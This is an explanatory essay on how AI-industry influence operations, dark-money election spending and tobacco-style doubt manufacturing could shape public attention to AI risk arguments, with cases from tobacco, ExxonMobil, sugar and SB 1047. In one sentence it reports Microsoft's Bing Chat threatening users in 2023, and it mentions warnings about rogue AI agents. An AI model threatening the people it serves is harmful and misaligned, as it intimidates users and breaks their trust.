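# How Industry Influence Operations Could Shape Which AI Risk Arguments the Public Hears

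## What counts as an influence operation, and what salience means

Build American AI, a US non-profit with ties to the technology industry, reportedly paid social media influencers to praise American AI and present China's AI progress as a threat. IBTimes UK described the payments in *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED. Followers who became worried about China could not easily tell how much of their worry was based on evidence and how much was a result of the payments.

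People object to artificial intelligence because they expect it to take their jobs, fear that its makers will lose control of it, or dislike how much electricity and water data centres use. Each of these objections is a risk argument, meaning a reasoned claim that AI causes or could cause a particular harm. The public and its representatives can attend to only a few risk arguments at once, and AI companies, like tobacco and oil companies before them, stand to gain or lose depending on which ones get attention. Many attempts to influence this are open and ordinary, but others work only as long as the audience does not know who is behind them.

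### Hidden sponsors and inflated support

The phrase "influence operation" has a broad sense and a narrow one. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any organised attempt to affect an audience or an outcome, including attempts by advertisers and activists as well as governments. It judges whether an operation is acceptable by how open its origins are, the quality of its content and what it urges people to do. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the phrase just as broadly, applying it to election spending that it calls an open effort.

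The narrow sense of "influence operation" better suits the question of hidden persuasion. It means an organised effort to change opinion or policy that hides or misstates who is behind it or how much support it has.

One test of an influence operation is whether its sponsor is hidden. Yadav and colleagues recount that during the occupation of Iraq, the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to run stories that American troops had written, and readers took them for local journalism.

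The other test is whether the campaign misrepresents how much support it has. Yadav and colleagues cite research which found that automated accounts produced a quarter of the climate change discussion on Twitter on an average day around the time in 2017 when President Trump announced that the US would leave the Paris climate agreement. A reader of that discussion would have overestimated how many people held the views in it. The figure does not show who ran the accounts, so it is evidence about support, not sponsorship. Astroturfing, which means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, usually fails both tests.

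A message with a concealed sponsor is an influence operation even if it is accurate. A false advertisement with the company's name on it is not, although Yadav and colleagues would find both unacceptable.

Open lobbying and signed advertising therefore fall outside the definition, as does much of what Build American AI does. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group announced it would spend millions of dollars on a campaign for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Advertisements from that campaign are not an influence operation if they carry the group's name and do not exaggerate its following. The same organisation could still run another campaign that does count as one.

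Sincere advocacy falls outside the definition too, even when it happens to suit a company. A researcher who argues in public, unpaid, that AI could escape human control is not taking part in an influence operation just because a large laboratory would profit from the resulting rules. But if a company secretly pays someone who already agrees with it to say so more often, the campaign fails the sponsor test even if every word is honest.

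### Super PACs and dark-money groups

US election law complicates the sponsor test, because viewers may learn very little from the name on an advertisement. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. A dark-money group is a non-profit that may spend on politics without naming its donors. Many register as "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. When a dark-money group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the group in its filings, but public records may not show who funded the group.

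In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) traced the money behind more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules it sees as constraining innovation, gets money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic audiences and American Mission for Republican ones. Its main opponent, Public First Action, wants AI safety rules and takes money from the AI company Anthropic. Public First Action and Build American AI, which is tied to Leading the Future, are both 501(c)(4) organizations and don't have to name their donors, but Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action.

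Many of the resulting advertisements never mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one in which American Mission promoted a Republican candidate for Congress, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" who backed technology investment to "defeat China". American Mission signed the advertisement and Leading the Future filed its list of donors, so this does not count as an influence operation. A voter would still have needed to read two sets of filings to learn that AI investors had paid for it.

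### Salience, agenda-setting and framing

Salience is how much attention an issue gets and how readily people name it as important. Agenda-setting is the effect of media coverage on salience, as distinct from its effect on what people think of the issue.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named agenda-setting and published the first evidence for it in 1972. *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) describes their method. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much space, time and prominence each issue received in the news those voters used: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, two news magazines and two evening television broadcasts. The voters' ranking of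 issues matched the media's almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the influence ran from the media to the voters.

A correlation among a hundred people in one town cannot settle that. Editors may have been following their readers' interests, or both may have been reacting to the same events. To address this problem, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small news outlets and had groups of them publish articles on approved subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Twitter discussion of the wider policy area rose by about 63% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. Because the dates were random, the increase cannot be explained by outlets responding to existing public interest, though posting about an issue is not the same as ranking it first.

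Whether coverage also changes opinions is less clear. Weiss points to hundreds of studies since the mid-1980s in which it does. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such effect in four experiments with a major outlet. Readers learned a good deal from articles that editors chose, and nearly as much from sponsored content, which anyone can buy, on the same sites. Neither shifted political attitudes or policy preferences in the short term. If that holds for AI, a sponsor can fairly easily pay to have its arguments heard but can do little to change people's opinions, so it would do better to try to influence which risk they think about.

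Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, report that agenda-setting is strongest for issues that do not directly touch most people's lives, such as foreign policy. Few people have encountered an AI system that escaped its makers' control or seen the rivalry between American and Chinese laboratories first-hand, so they depend on what they read. People who live near a data centre can see its effects for themselves. Agenda-setting also depends on trust. Weiss notes that people are less likely to take their priorities from a source they find unbelievable. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which gives those companies a reason to have others deliver their messages.

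Framing concerns which side of an issue people see. The political scientist Robert Entman, quoted by Weaver and colleagues, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ..." in a way that favours a particular account of the problem, its cause or its remedy. For example, a news story can present a data centre as a burden on electricity bills or as a means of competing with China. Both stories raise the salience of data centres, but they support opposite policies.

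A risk's salience can differ from its seriousness, which is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Weaver and colleagues report that between 1992 and 1994 the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate was falling. Concern followed newspaper coverage (a correlation of 0.70), and it followed stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person even more closely (0.78). Salience can also fall as coverage rises. In the German election of 1990, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of the former East Germany, nearly all of it optimistic, and people who read the paper more became less likely to regard the region's problems as important. A company could therefore make a risk less salient by keeping news coverage of it optimistic, without keeping it out of the news.

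### The arguments that compete for attention

Seven risk arguments take up most of the public debate on AI. The table shows who stands to gain or lose when each is prominent. These interests follow from what an organisation sells or campaigns for, and do not show that anyone has acted on them.

| Risk argument | Who gains if it is prominent | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them | Safety researchers and their funders; laboratories that sell themselves as careful; large firms, if small rivals cannot afford the resulting rules | Laboratories facing tests or delays; developers who release models for anyone to download |
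| Misuse: people use AI for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons | Security agencies and contractors; firms that keep their models closed | Developers who release models for anyone to download |
| Job loss | Unions and politicians who campaign for workers; sometimes AI sellers, since the warning also advertises the product | AI sellers, if taxes or limits on automation follow |
| Harm to children | Child-safety groups; sellers of age checks | Makers of consumer chatbots and companion apps, far more than firms that sell to businesses |
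| Surveillance and bias | Civil rights groups; auditors | Sellers of facial recognition, hiring and policing tools, and their government customers |
| Energy and water | Residents who oppose data centres | Data centre builders, chipmakers and any laboratory that needs more computing power |
| Falling behind China | Firms and investors who oppose new rules; defence contractors | Advocates of slower development; chipmakers, if the remedy is a ban on exports |

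The press has not covered these risks equally. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the US sample, 37% of articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, a category that includes both jobs and energy, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered safety failures, which include loss of control. Right-leaning US outlets covered malicious use more often (43%) and socioeconomic and environmental harms much less often (26%, against 37% in left-leaning outlets). Framing also differed within categories. On safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about flimsy safeguards and right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of civilisation. The sample excludes paywalled articles and ends before the disputes of 2026.

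Polls from autumn 2026 show wide concern about several of these risks. A Quinnipiac University poll found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though more of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, with the parties much further apart on environmental harm and foreign competition. These figures are a poor measure of salience because the pollster names the risks, whereas McCombs and Shaw let voters name the issues themselves. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, noted that 37% of respondents took a middle answer when the Pew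 Research Center offered one, although all five surveys Roser compared found more negative views of AI than positive.

AI companies do not all have the same interests. In 2023 the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observed, in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, that the rules some leading companies were then requesting would be expensive to follow and so would hold back start-ups, while investors in newer firms fought regulation. Schneier and Sanders openly side with campaigners against present-day harms, but their point about costs does not depend on that. The China argument divides the industry differently. Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers need, would like to sell more of them in China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing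 influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* documents influencer posts from 2025 and 2026, most with no sign of sponsorship, that defended those sales, and others that attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke".

### From sponsor to policy

In a campaign that works through public opinion, a sponsor pays a messenger, the messenger's claims reach the news or social media, the coverage makes the issue more salient, and officials then give it higher priority. The messenger matters because audiences discount claims from interested parties. Before the invasion of Iraq, the US State Department sponsored media training for Iraqi dissidents. An anonymous official told reporters that an American could call for regime change but it was "quite another thing when Iraqis do it".

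An influence operation can fail at any step. Its posts may go unread, or voters may worry while legislators do nothing. Audiences and politicians also shape what editors cover, and a large enough event will draw the attention of the press, the public and the government at the same time. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, which could have raised concern about human survival without any sponsor's involvement. A rise in attention after a campaign is therefore weak evidence that the campaign caused it.

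Election spending can affect AI laws without making any AI risk more salient to the public. For example, an advertisement that never mentions AI can help elect the people who will vote on those laws.

### Documented, traced and inferred

We can sort claims about hidden sponsors into three grades by how well the evidence supports them. In an invented example, a group called Families for Open Technology campaigns against a bill that an AI company, Larkfield, dislikes.

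The link is documented if it rests on the sponsor's own records or admission. For example, if a court released emails in which a Larkfield executive approved the group's budget and asked it to keep the company's name off the website, there would be little doubt about the link.

It is traced if money or technical evidence connects Larkfield to the group. A tax filing might show that a foundation financed by Larkfield supplied most of the group's income, or the group's advertisements might run from Larkfield's advertising account. Either would establish a connection, but wouldn't show who chose the message.

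It is inferred if the only evidence is that the message matches the interest. The group's leaflet makes the same three points as Larkfield's submission to the legislature, and nothing else connects the two. Larkfield may have written the leaflet, or the group may have read the submission and agreed with it. Such matches are easy to find and prove little, because nearly every argument in the table above suits somebody with money to spend.

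The evidence for links within one campaign can be of different grades. Model Republic traced a campaign's influencer posts to a marketing agency, Urban Legend, using web addresses that sent readers through a shared tracking domain and often contained the agency's name. That does not establish who hired the agency. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. Other posts suited Nvidia, but that alone does not show that Nvidia paid for them.

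## How companies manufacture doubt about a risk

A company whose product turns out to be dangerous only needs people to believe that experts still disagree about the danger. Customers will then keep buying and legislators will wait, even if no one is convinced that the product is safe. Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make the evidence for a harm look less settled than it is. Such campaigns tend to follow the same sequence. The company first declares its respect for science and asks for more research. It then funds and publicises dissenters and demands a standard of proof that no study could meet, which delays the regulation it fears.

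### The tobacco companies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) traces the American cigarette companies' alarm to two publications. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and the following year doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York (on the 15th according to PBS's *A Council of War*, on the 14th according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*). They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to one of the firm's memos, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". Another described the link with cancer as "a serious problem of public relations".

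*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. As a result, the companies ran an advertisement in 448 newspapers in January 1954, reaching an estimated 43 million people. The text, which Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces, is polite throughout. The companies called the mouse researchers "doctors of professional standing" and said that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research. They then said that the authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof" that smoking caused it. They promised to pay for more research, under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity".

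The Tobacco Industry Research Committee fits the narrow sense of an influence operation better than the Frank Statement that announced it, which the companies signed. Tobacco Tactics reports that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In 1959 the committee's scientific director, the geneticist C. C. Little, listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. The law firm Covington & Burling noted privately in 1963 that most of the committee's research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". The industry nevertheless publicised its research spending, more than $300 million over about 40 years, as a sign that even a great deal of research had not settled the question.

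Some of the research the committee supported was good. Wilhelm Hueper, for example, showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues point out that this helped cigarette makers by giving them another cause of the disease to talk about.

The committee also promoted dissent that it had not paid for. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. From 1949 to 1987, a federal policy called the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the industry used the policy to insist on coverage of science that suited it.

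The companies set a standard of proof that nobody could have met. In the Frank Statement they treated animal experiments as inconclusive and said that the statistics on smokers could apply equally to "many other aspects of modern life". Researchers cannot ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they had few other kinds of evidence to offer. In a 1960 court case, Little testified that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. Tobacco companies later drew up their own standards, called "Good Epidemiology Practice", which *Turning the tables on industry narratives* describes as a pseudo-standard for discrediting sound evidence.

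The best-known statement of the tobacco industry's strategy, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document in the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* identifies the document as a plan for cigarette advertisements with editorial text about smoking and disease, but can only guess at who wrote it. The writer recommended doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a way of "establishing a controversy". The company developed the advertisements and tested them on focus groups. But the writer also wrote of putting across "the real facts", and a related document calls the link with cancer a "false conviction". So although the memo is excellent evidence of the method, it is poor evidence that its author knew cigarettes were deadly.

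Some of the doubt about smoking's harms in the 1950s was sincere, so judging the companies requires evidence of what they knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link* reports that Allan Brandt, a medical historian testifying for the US government against the industry, conceded that some prominent researchers remained unconvinced even after 1959. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Kessler still ruled that the companies had "falsely denied" the harms of smoking for decades, starting in the 1950s, because their own documents acknowledged the link while they disputed it in public. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking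 and lung cancer. R.J. Reynolds signed the Frank Statement the following January. Because it held Teague's review, the company had much less excuse for claiming "no proof" than an independent sceptic, who could have written the same thing in good faith.

Companies could also delay a rule by offering a weaker one. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a major UK-based tobacco company, which shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary codes on marketing and pack labelling did not work. They promoted the codes anyway to avoid binding laws and gain credibility with governments.

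### ExxonMobil

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes measured the same gap between a company's private and public statements. They coded 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 by the position each took on whether climate change is real and caused by people. The documents included internal papers, peer-reviewed articles by company scientists, and advertorials (paid editorials) in the *New York Times*. Allowing for doubt that was reasonable at the time, 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

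The company published some of its science in peer-reviewed papers, but it told newspaper readers something different from what it told specialists. However, Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Mobil placed the earlier advertorials, while Exxon did much of the early internal research, so for those years the comparison is partly between two firms.

### Twenty-eight tactics

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares deceptive tactics across five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries; Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose physicists played down global warming, together with some allied scientists. Goldberg and Vandenberg first listed each deceptive action they found in the tobacco industry's own documents and in books, articles and journalism about the industry. They then went through the other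 four cases in turn, adding to the list and widening its definitions, and ended with 28 tactics.

All five groups had five of the tactics in common. They attacked the design of unwelcome studies over flaws that barely affected the results, recruited reputable people to speak for them, misrepresented data, used absolute or exaggerated language such as "junk science", and sought improper influence over government. Only the tobacco industry altered its product to make it look healthier, and only the climate group used straw man arguments. Three of the five hid their involvement, for instance through ghostwriters or shell companies, but the other two did not, so a campaign can evidently manufacture doubt without hiding its sponsor.

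The list is more useful for knowing what to look for than for judging which tactics work. Goldberg and Vandenberg call the five shared tactics the most effective, but they chose cases that were already notorious, did not review the literature systematically, and measured no effects. They also had no comparison group of honest organisations. They acknowledge that health campaigners also exaggerate and that scientific societies also hold one-sided conferences, so finding one or two of the tactics in a company's conduct shows very little. They give more weight to a combination of many tactics, and to those with few innocent uses, such as suppressing evidence. Most companies may use none of these tactics; *The Disinformation Playbook*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against such practices, attributes them to a small minority of companies.

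### How honest studies can mislead

A company can misrepresent data without making a false statement, forging results or hiding a paper. Suppose scientists have carried out 20 honest studies of a chemical, all of the same size and quality. Sixteen find harm and four do not, as can easily happen by chance when an effect is real but modest. The company sends the four to a policymaker who has also come across four of the other sixteen. The policymaker now has eight studies, split evenly, and reasonably concludes that the science is unsettled.

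Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing, and built a computer model to find out when it works. The scientists in the model choose between option A, which succeeds half the time, and option B, which succeeds 55% of the time in a typical run. They know only that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A, and each starts with a random level of confidence that it is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a set number of times, tell their neighbours in the network the results, and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

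Under that rule, only the number of successes minus the number of failures in each study matters. If the success rate is either 55% or 45%, each net success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, or about 1.22. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that B is better moves to about 33% after seeing six successes and four failures. A second study with four successes and six failures returns them to 25%. By the same arithmetic, the policymaker with the eight chemical studies ends up where they started.

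The model's policymakers do no research. They start out doubtful about B, listen to some of the scientists, and also hear from a propagandist who sees every result and passes on only those that favour A. Their average belief from one round to the next follows a simple equation:

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

Here B(t) is the policymaker's current belief that B is better. The scientists' influence, Y_S, is always greater than 1, and the propagandist's influence, Y_P, is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, the policymaker's belief in the truth falls. In many runs the scientists all became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became more and more convinced of the opposite.

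The propagandist depends on misleading results, which are most common in small studies. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten trials will show more failures than successes. That share falls to about 13% with 100 trials and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. Misleading results are also rarer when the effect is larger. If B succeeds 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-trial studies mislead. Adding scientists does not necessarily help, because a policymaker who still listens to the same few people gains nothing from the extra work, while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

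Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies of its own and publish only the convenient ones. The best approach was to break the work into the smallest possible pieces. From 1,000 single trials of B, the propagandist could expect about 450 failures to report, whereas one study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly support B. Even so, sharing other people's results was often the better strategy, since it costs little and nobody can dismiss the findings as the company's own. (Paying for research has other advantages for a company, which belong with the funding of universities.)

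Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, a reporter gave policymakers one result supporting each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but this "fair" reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than two randomly chosen results would have, and often made them much less accurate.

The model shows that selective sharing could have worked for the tobacco industry. It cannot show how much this tactic delayed cigarette regulation, since smoking was also popular and the companies gave money to politicians. The policymakers in the model also take each result at face value and never ask why someone sent it to them. A real official can ask how many studies exist and what all of them found, and in the case of the chemical would then learn about the other twelve studies.

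### Calls for evidence in AI policy

In 2024 several people who influence AI policy said regulation should wait for better evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued governments should leave existing rules alone until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it poses beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

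Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that such demands can work the way the tobacco industry's did. They set a passage from the Californians' letter beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart, but a careful scientist with thin evidence would use much the same words, so the resemblance can only support an inference about motive, the weakest of the three grades.

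Their stronger argument is about where evidence comes from. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that a jury may see an engineer's email about a hazard. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. A government that waits for more evidence will therefore hear most about the risks that are easy to study and that companies are willing to discuss.

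Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which governs how developers work. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with a government body, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. None requires lawmakers to decide in advance which risk is most serious, and all would produce information.

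There is a respectable case for requiring strong evidence before regulating AI. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if the policy is "highly committal". That leaves room for lighter measures, and the group called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more basic objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly capable AI mean little, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, a legislature that acted on such estimates could impose real costs, some of them on small firms, to prevent a harm it had no way to gauge.

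The two camps disagree less about evidence than about how bad it would be to be wrong. Casper and colleagues see little harm in process rules and say the worst outcome of registration is some unnecessary paperwork. Someone who expects paperwork to lead to licensing will see more harm. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information collected persuaded lawmakers to go further, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

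They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations. Readers should have been told, but the omission does not show that any company asked for the article or shaped its argument. The tobacco comparison is weaker here too. Cigarette makers disputed a harm that their own scientists had found, and nobody has produced an equivalent of Teague's review for the people who wanted more evidence about AI in 2024. Some AI companies are instead accused of exaggerating the risks.

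### Telling caution from delay

Internal documents are the best way to tell honest caution from a delaying tactic, because they show whether people said one thing in private and another in public. They usually come out late, if at all. The Plaza Hotel memos and Teague's review became public only decades after they could have affected the debate.

It is useful to ask people who want more evidence what evidence would change their minds. A sincere sceptic should be able to describe a finding that would be enough. Casper and colleagues criticise the Bommasani group on this point. The group's milestones for researchers and governments include a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, but the critics say that nobody could tell when these had been met, or that existing work arguably meets them already. Readers can also judge sceptics by how they respond to new evidence. Those who wrote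 in 2024 that AI had caused no serious incidents have had time to respond to incidents that have happened since.

Casper and colleagues' distinction suggests a further test: whether someone who says evidence is missing supports measures that would produce it. A company that says too little is known about its models, but opposes reporting incidents or admitting outside testers, is helping to keep it that way. The test can err in both directions. A small developer may oppose reporting rules because it cannot afford them, and a large one may endorse weak rules for the same reason tobacco companies endorsed voluntary codes.

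People who demand proof of a risk may not apply the same standard to their own predictions. In the letter where they asked for scientific evidence of catastrophic harm, Lofgren and the other representatives also warned that regulation could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness, a harm nobody had yet observed.

### Doubt about a rule: California's SB 1047

The Californians' letter was about SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Much of the argument was about what the bill would do, and readers can check those claims more easily than claims about the future of AI because the bill's text is public.

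The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, along with modified versions of those models if the modifications cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the bill was mostly process regulation with one important substantive rule, so the demand for stronger evidence counted more against the ban on risky releases than against the reporting duties.

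Some opponents said that developers could go to prison if somebody misused their models. The final text contained no such penalty, and the state attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits. The claim came from a provision in earlier drafts that legislators removed in August 2024, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so even those drafts did not threaten prison for failing to foresee misuse.

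Another claim was that the bill would end the open release of models, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded. The final text required developers to be able to shut down models and copies only if they controlled them. The worry still had some basis, because developers also had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models would not cause critical harm, which is harder once anyone can alter the model. The claim that the bill would crush start-ups also had some basis. Firms that spent less than the thresholds had no duties under the bill, but they could have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing models for others to build on.

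Casper and colleagues quote the demand in Newsom's veto message for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In the same message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and objected that the bill might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, so the message is not a clear example of delay. A false claim about a bill also doesn't show that a hidden sponsor was behind it. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most prominent opponents, campaigned against it under its own name.

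## How industry money shapes research and regulators' evidence

A company that shares only convenient studies is limited to what scientists have already published. By funding research, it can also influence what they study. It does not need to ask anyone to change a result, and the scientists it funds may be careful and honest.

Suppose ten laboratories study whether a social media app harms teenagers. Five run experiments in which people give up the app for a few weeks, and five follow the same teenagers for years. Short experiments tend to miss harms that build up slowly, so the app's owner funds the laboratories that run them. With the money, each of those laboratories publishes six papers a year instead of two, while the others still publish two. Short experiments now make up three quarters of new papers instead of half, although no researcher has changed methods or opinions. The funded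 scientists also have longer publication lists when they apply for promotion, and some will later review other people's papers.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial selection and distinguishes it from industrial distraction, in which a company pays for research on other causes of the harm its product is accused of. For example, Coca-Cola funded work on inactivity and obesity, and oil companies sponsored work on carbon footprints. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing falsehoods. That research may be sound and useful, but it treats misinformation as a problem with users more than with the product.

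Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* summarises a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, which found 36 studies of how companies influence research priorities across many industries. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies favour work on things they can sell. Food companies, for instance, tend to fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product, rather than whole diets. Companies could produce that pattern without trying to mislead anyone. Seven other studies used internal industry documents and are better evidence of intent, because they describe companies reshaping whole fields to support their legal and policy positions. The remaining ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, most of whom knew that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

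### The sugar industry

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade body, sponsored its first project on heart disease, a literature review by Harvard nutrition researchers. Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, reconstructed the arrangement from the foundation's own documents. The foundation paid about $50,000 in 2016 dollars, set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and saw drafts. The review singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it without disclosing the foundation's funding or involvement.

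David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, who study the history of public health, dispute many people's conclusion that the sugar industry derailed decades of dietary advice. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) quotes their verdict on the Harvard documents: "There was no 'smoking gun.'" The payment is documented, which is the strictest of the three grades of evidence, but its effect on policy is not. If the Harvard researchers already blamed fat before they were paid, the foundation only had to select them, without changing their minds.

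The sugar industry's involvement in dental research is a clearer example of industry changing which questions researchers study. By the 1960s, the industry could not plausibly deny that sugar rots teeth. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, which draws on 319 internal documents from the papers of a chemist who advised the industry, describes how it instead funded research on ways to prevent decay without eating less sugar, including a vaccine and enzymes that would break up plaque. When the US National Institute of Dental Research was planning its 1971 programme on tooth decay, the industry submitted a report, and the institute used 78% of it in its first call for research proposals. Scientists who answered that call could do excellent work without testing whether people should eat less sugar.

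### Computer science professors

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made an early attempt to measure technology companies' ties to the academics who study AI. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme for recruiting scientists. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to graduate funding and past employment, including internships. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

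| Professors | Direct company funding, where sources are known | The same, as a share of everyone | Any financial tie, where known | The same, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 29% | 84% (125 of 148) | 47% |
| AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 36% | 88% (75 of 85) | 56% |
| AI ethics | 58% (19 of 33) | 39% | 97% (32 of 33) | 65% |

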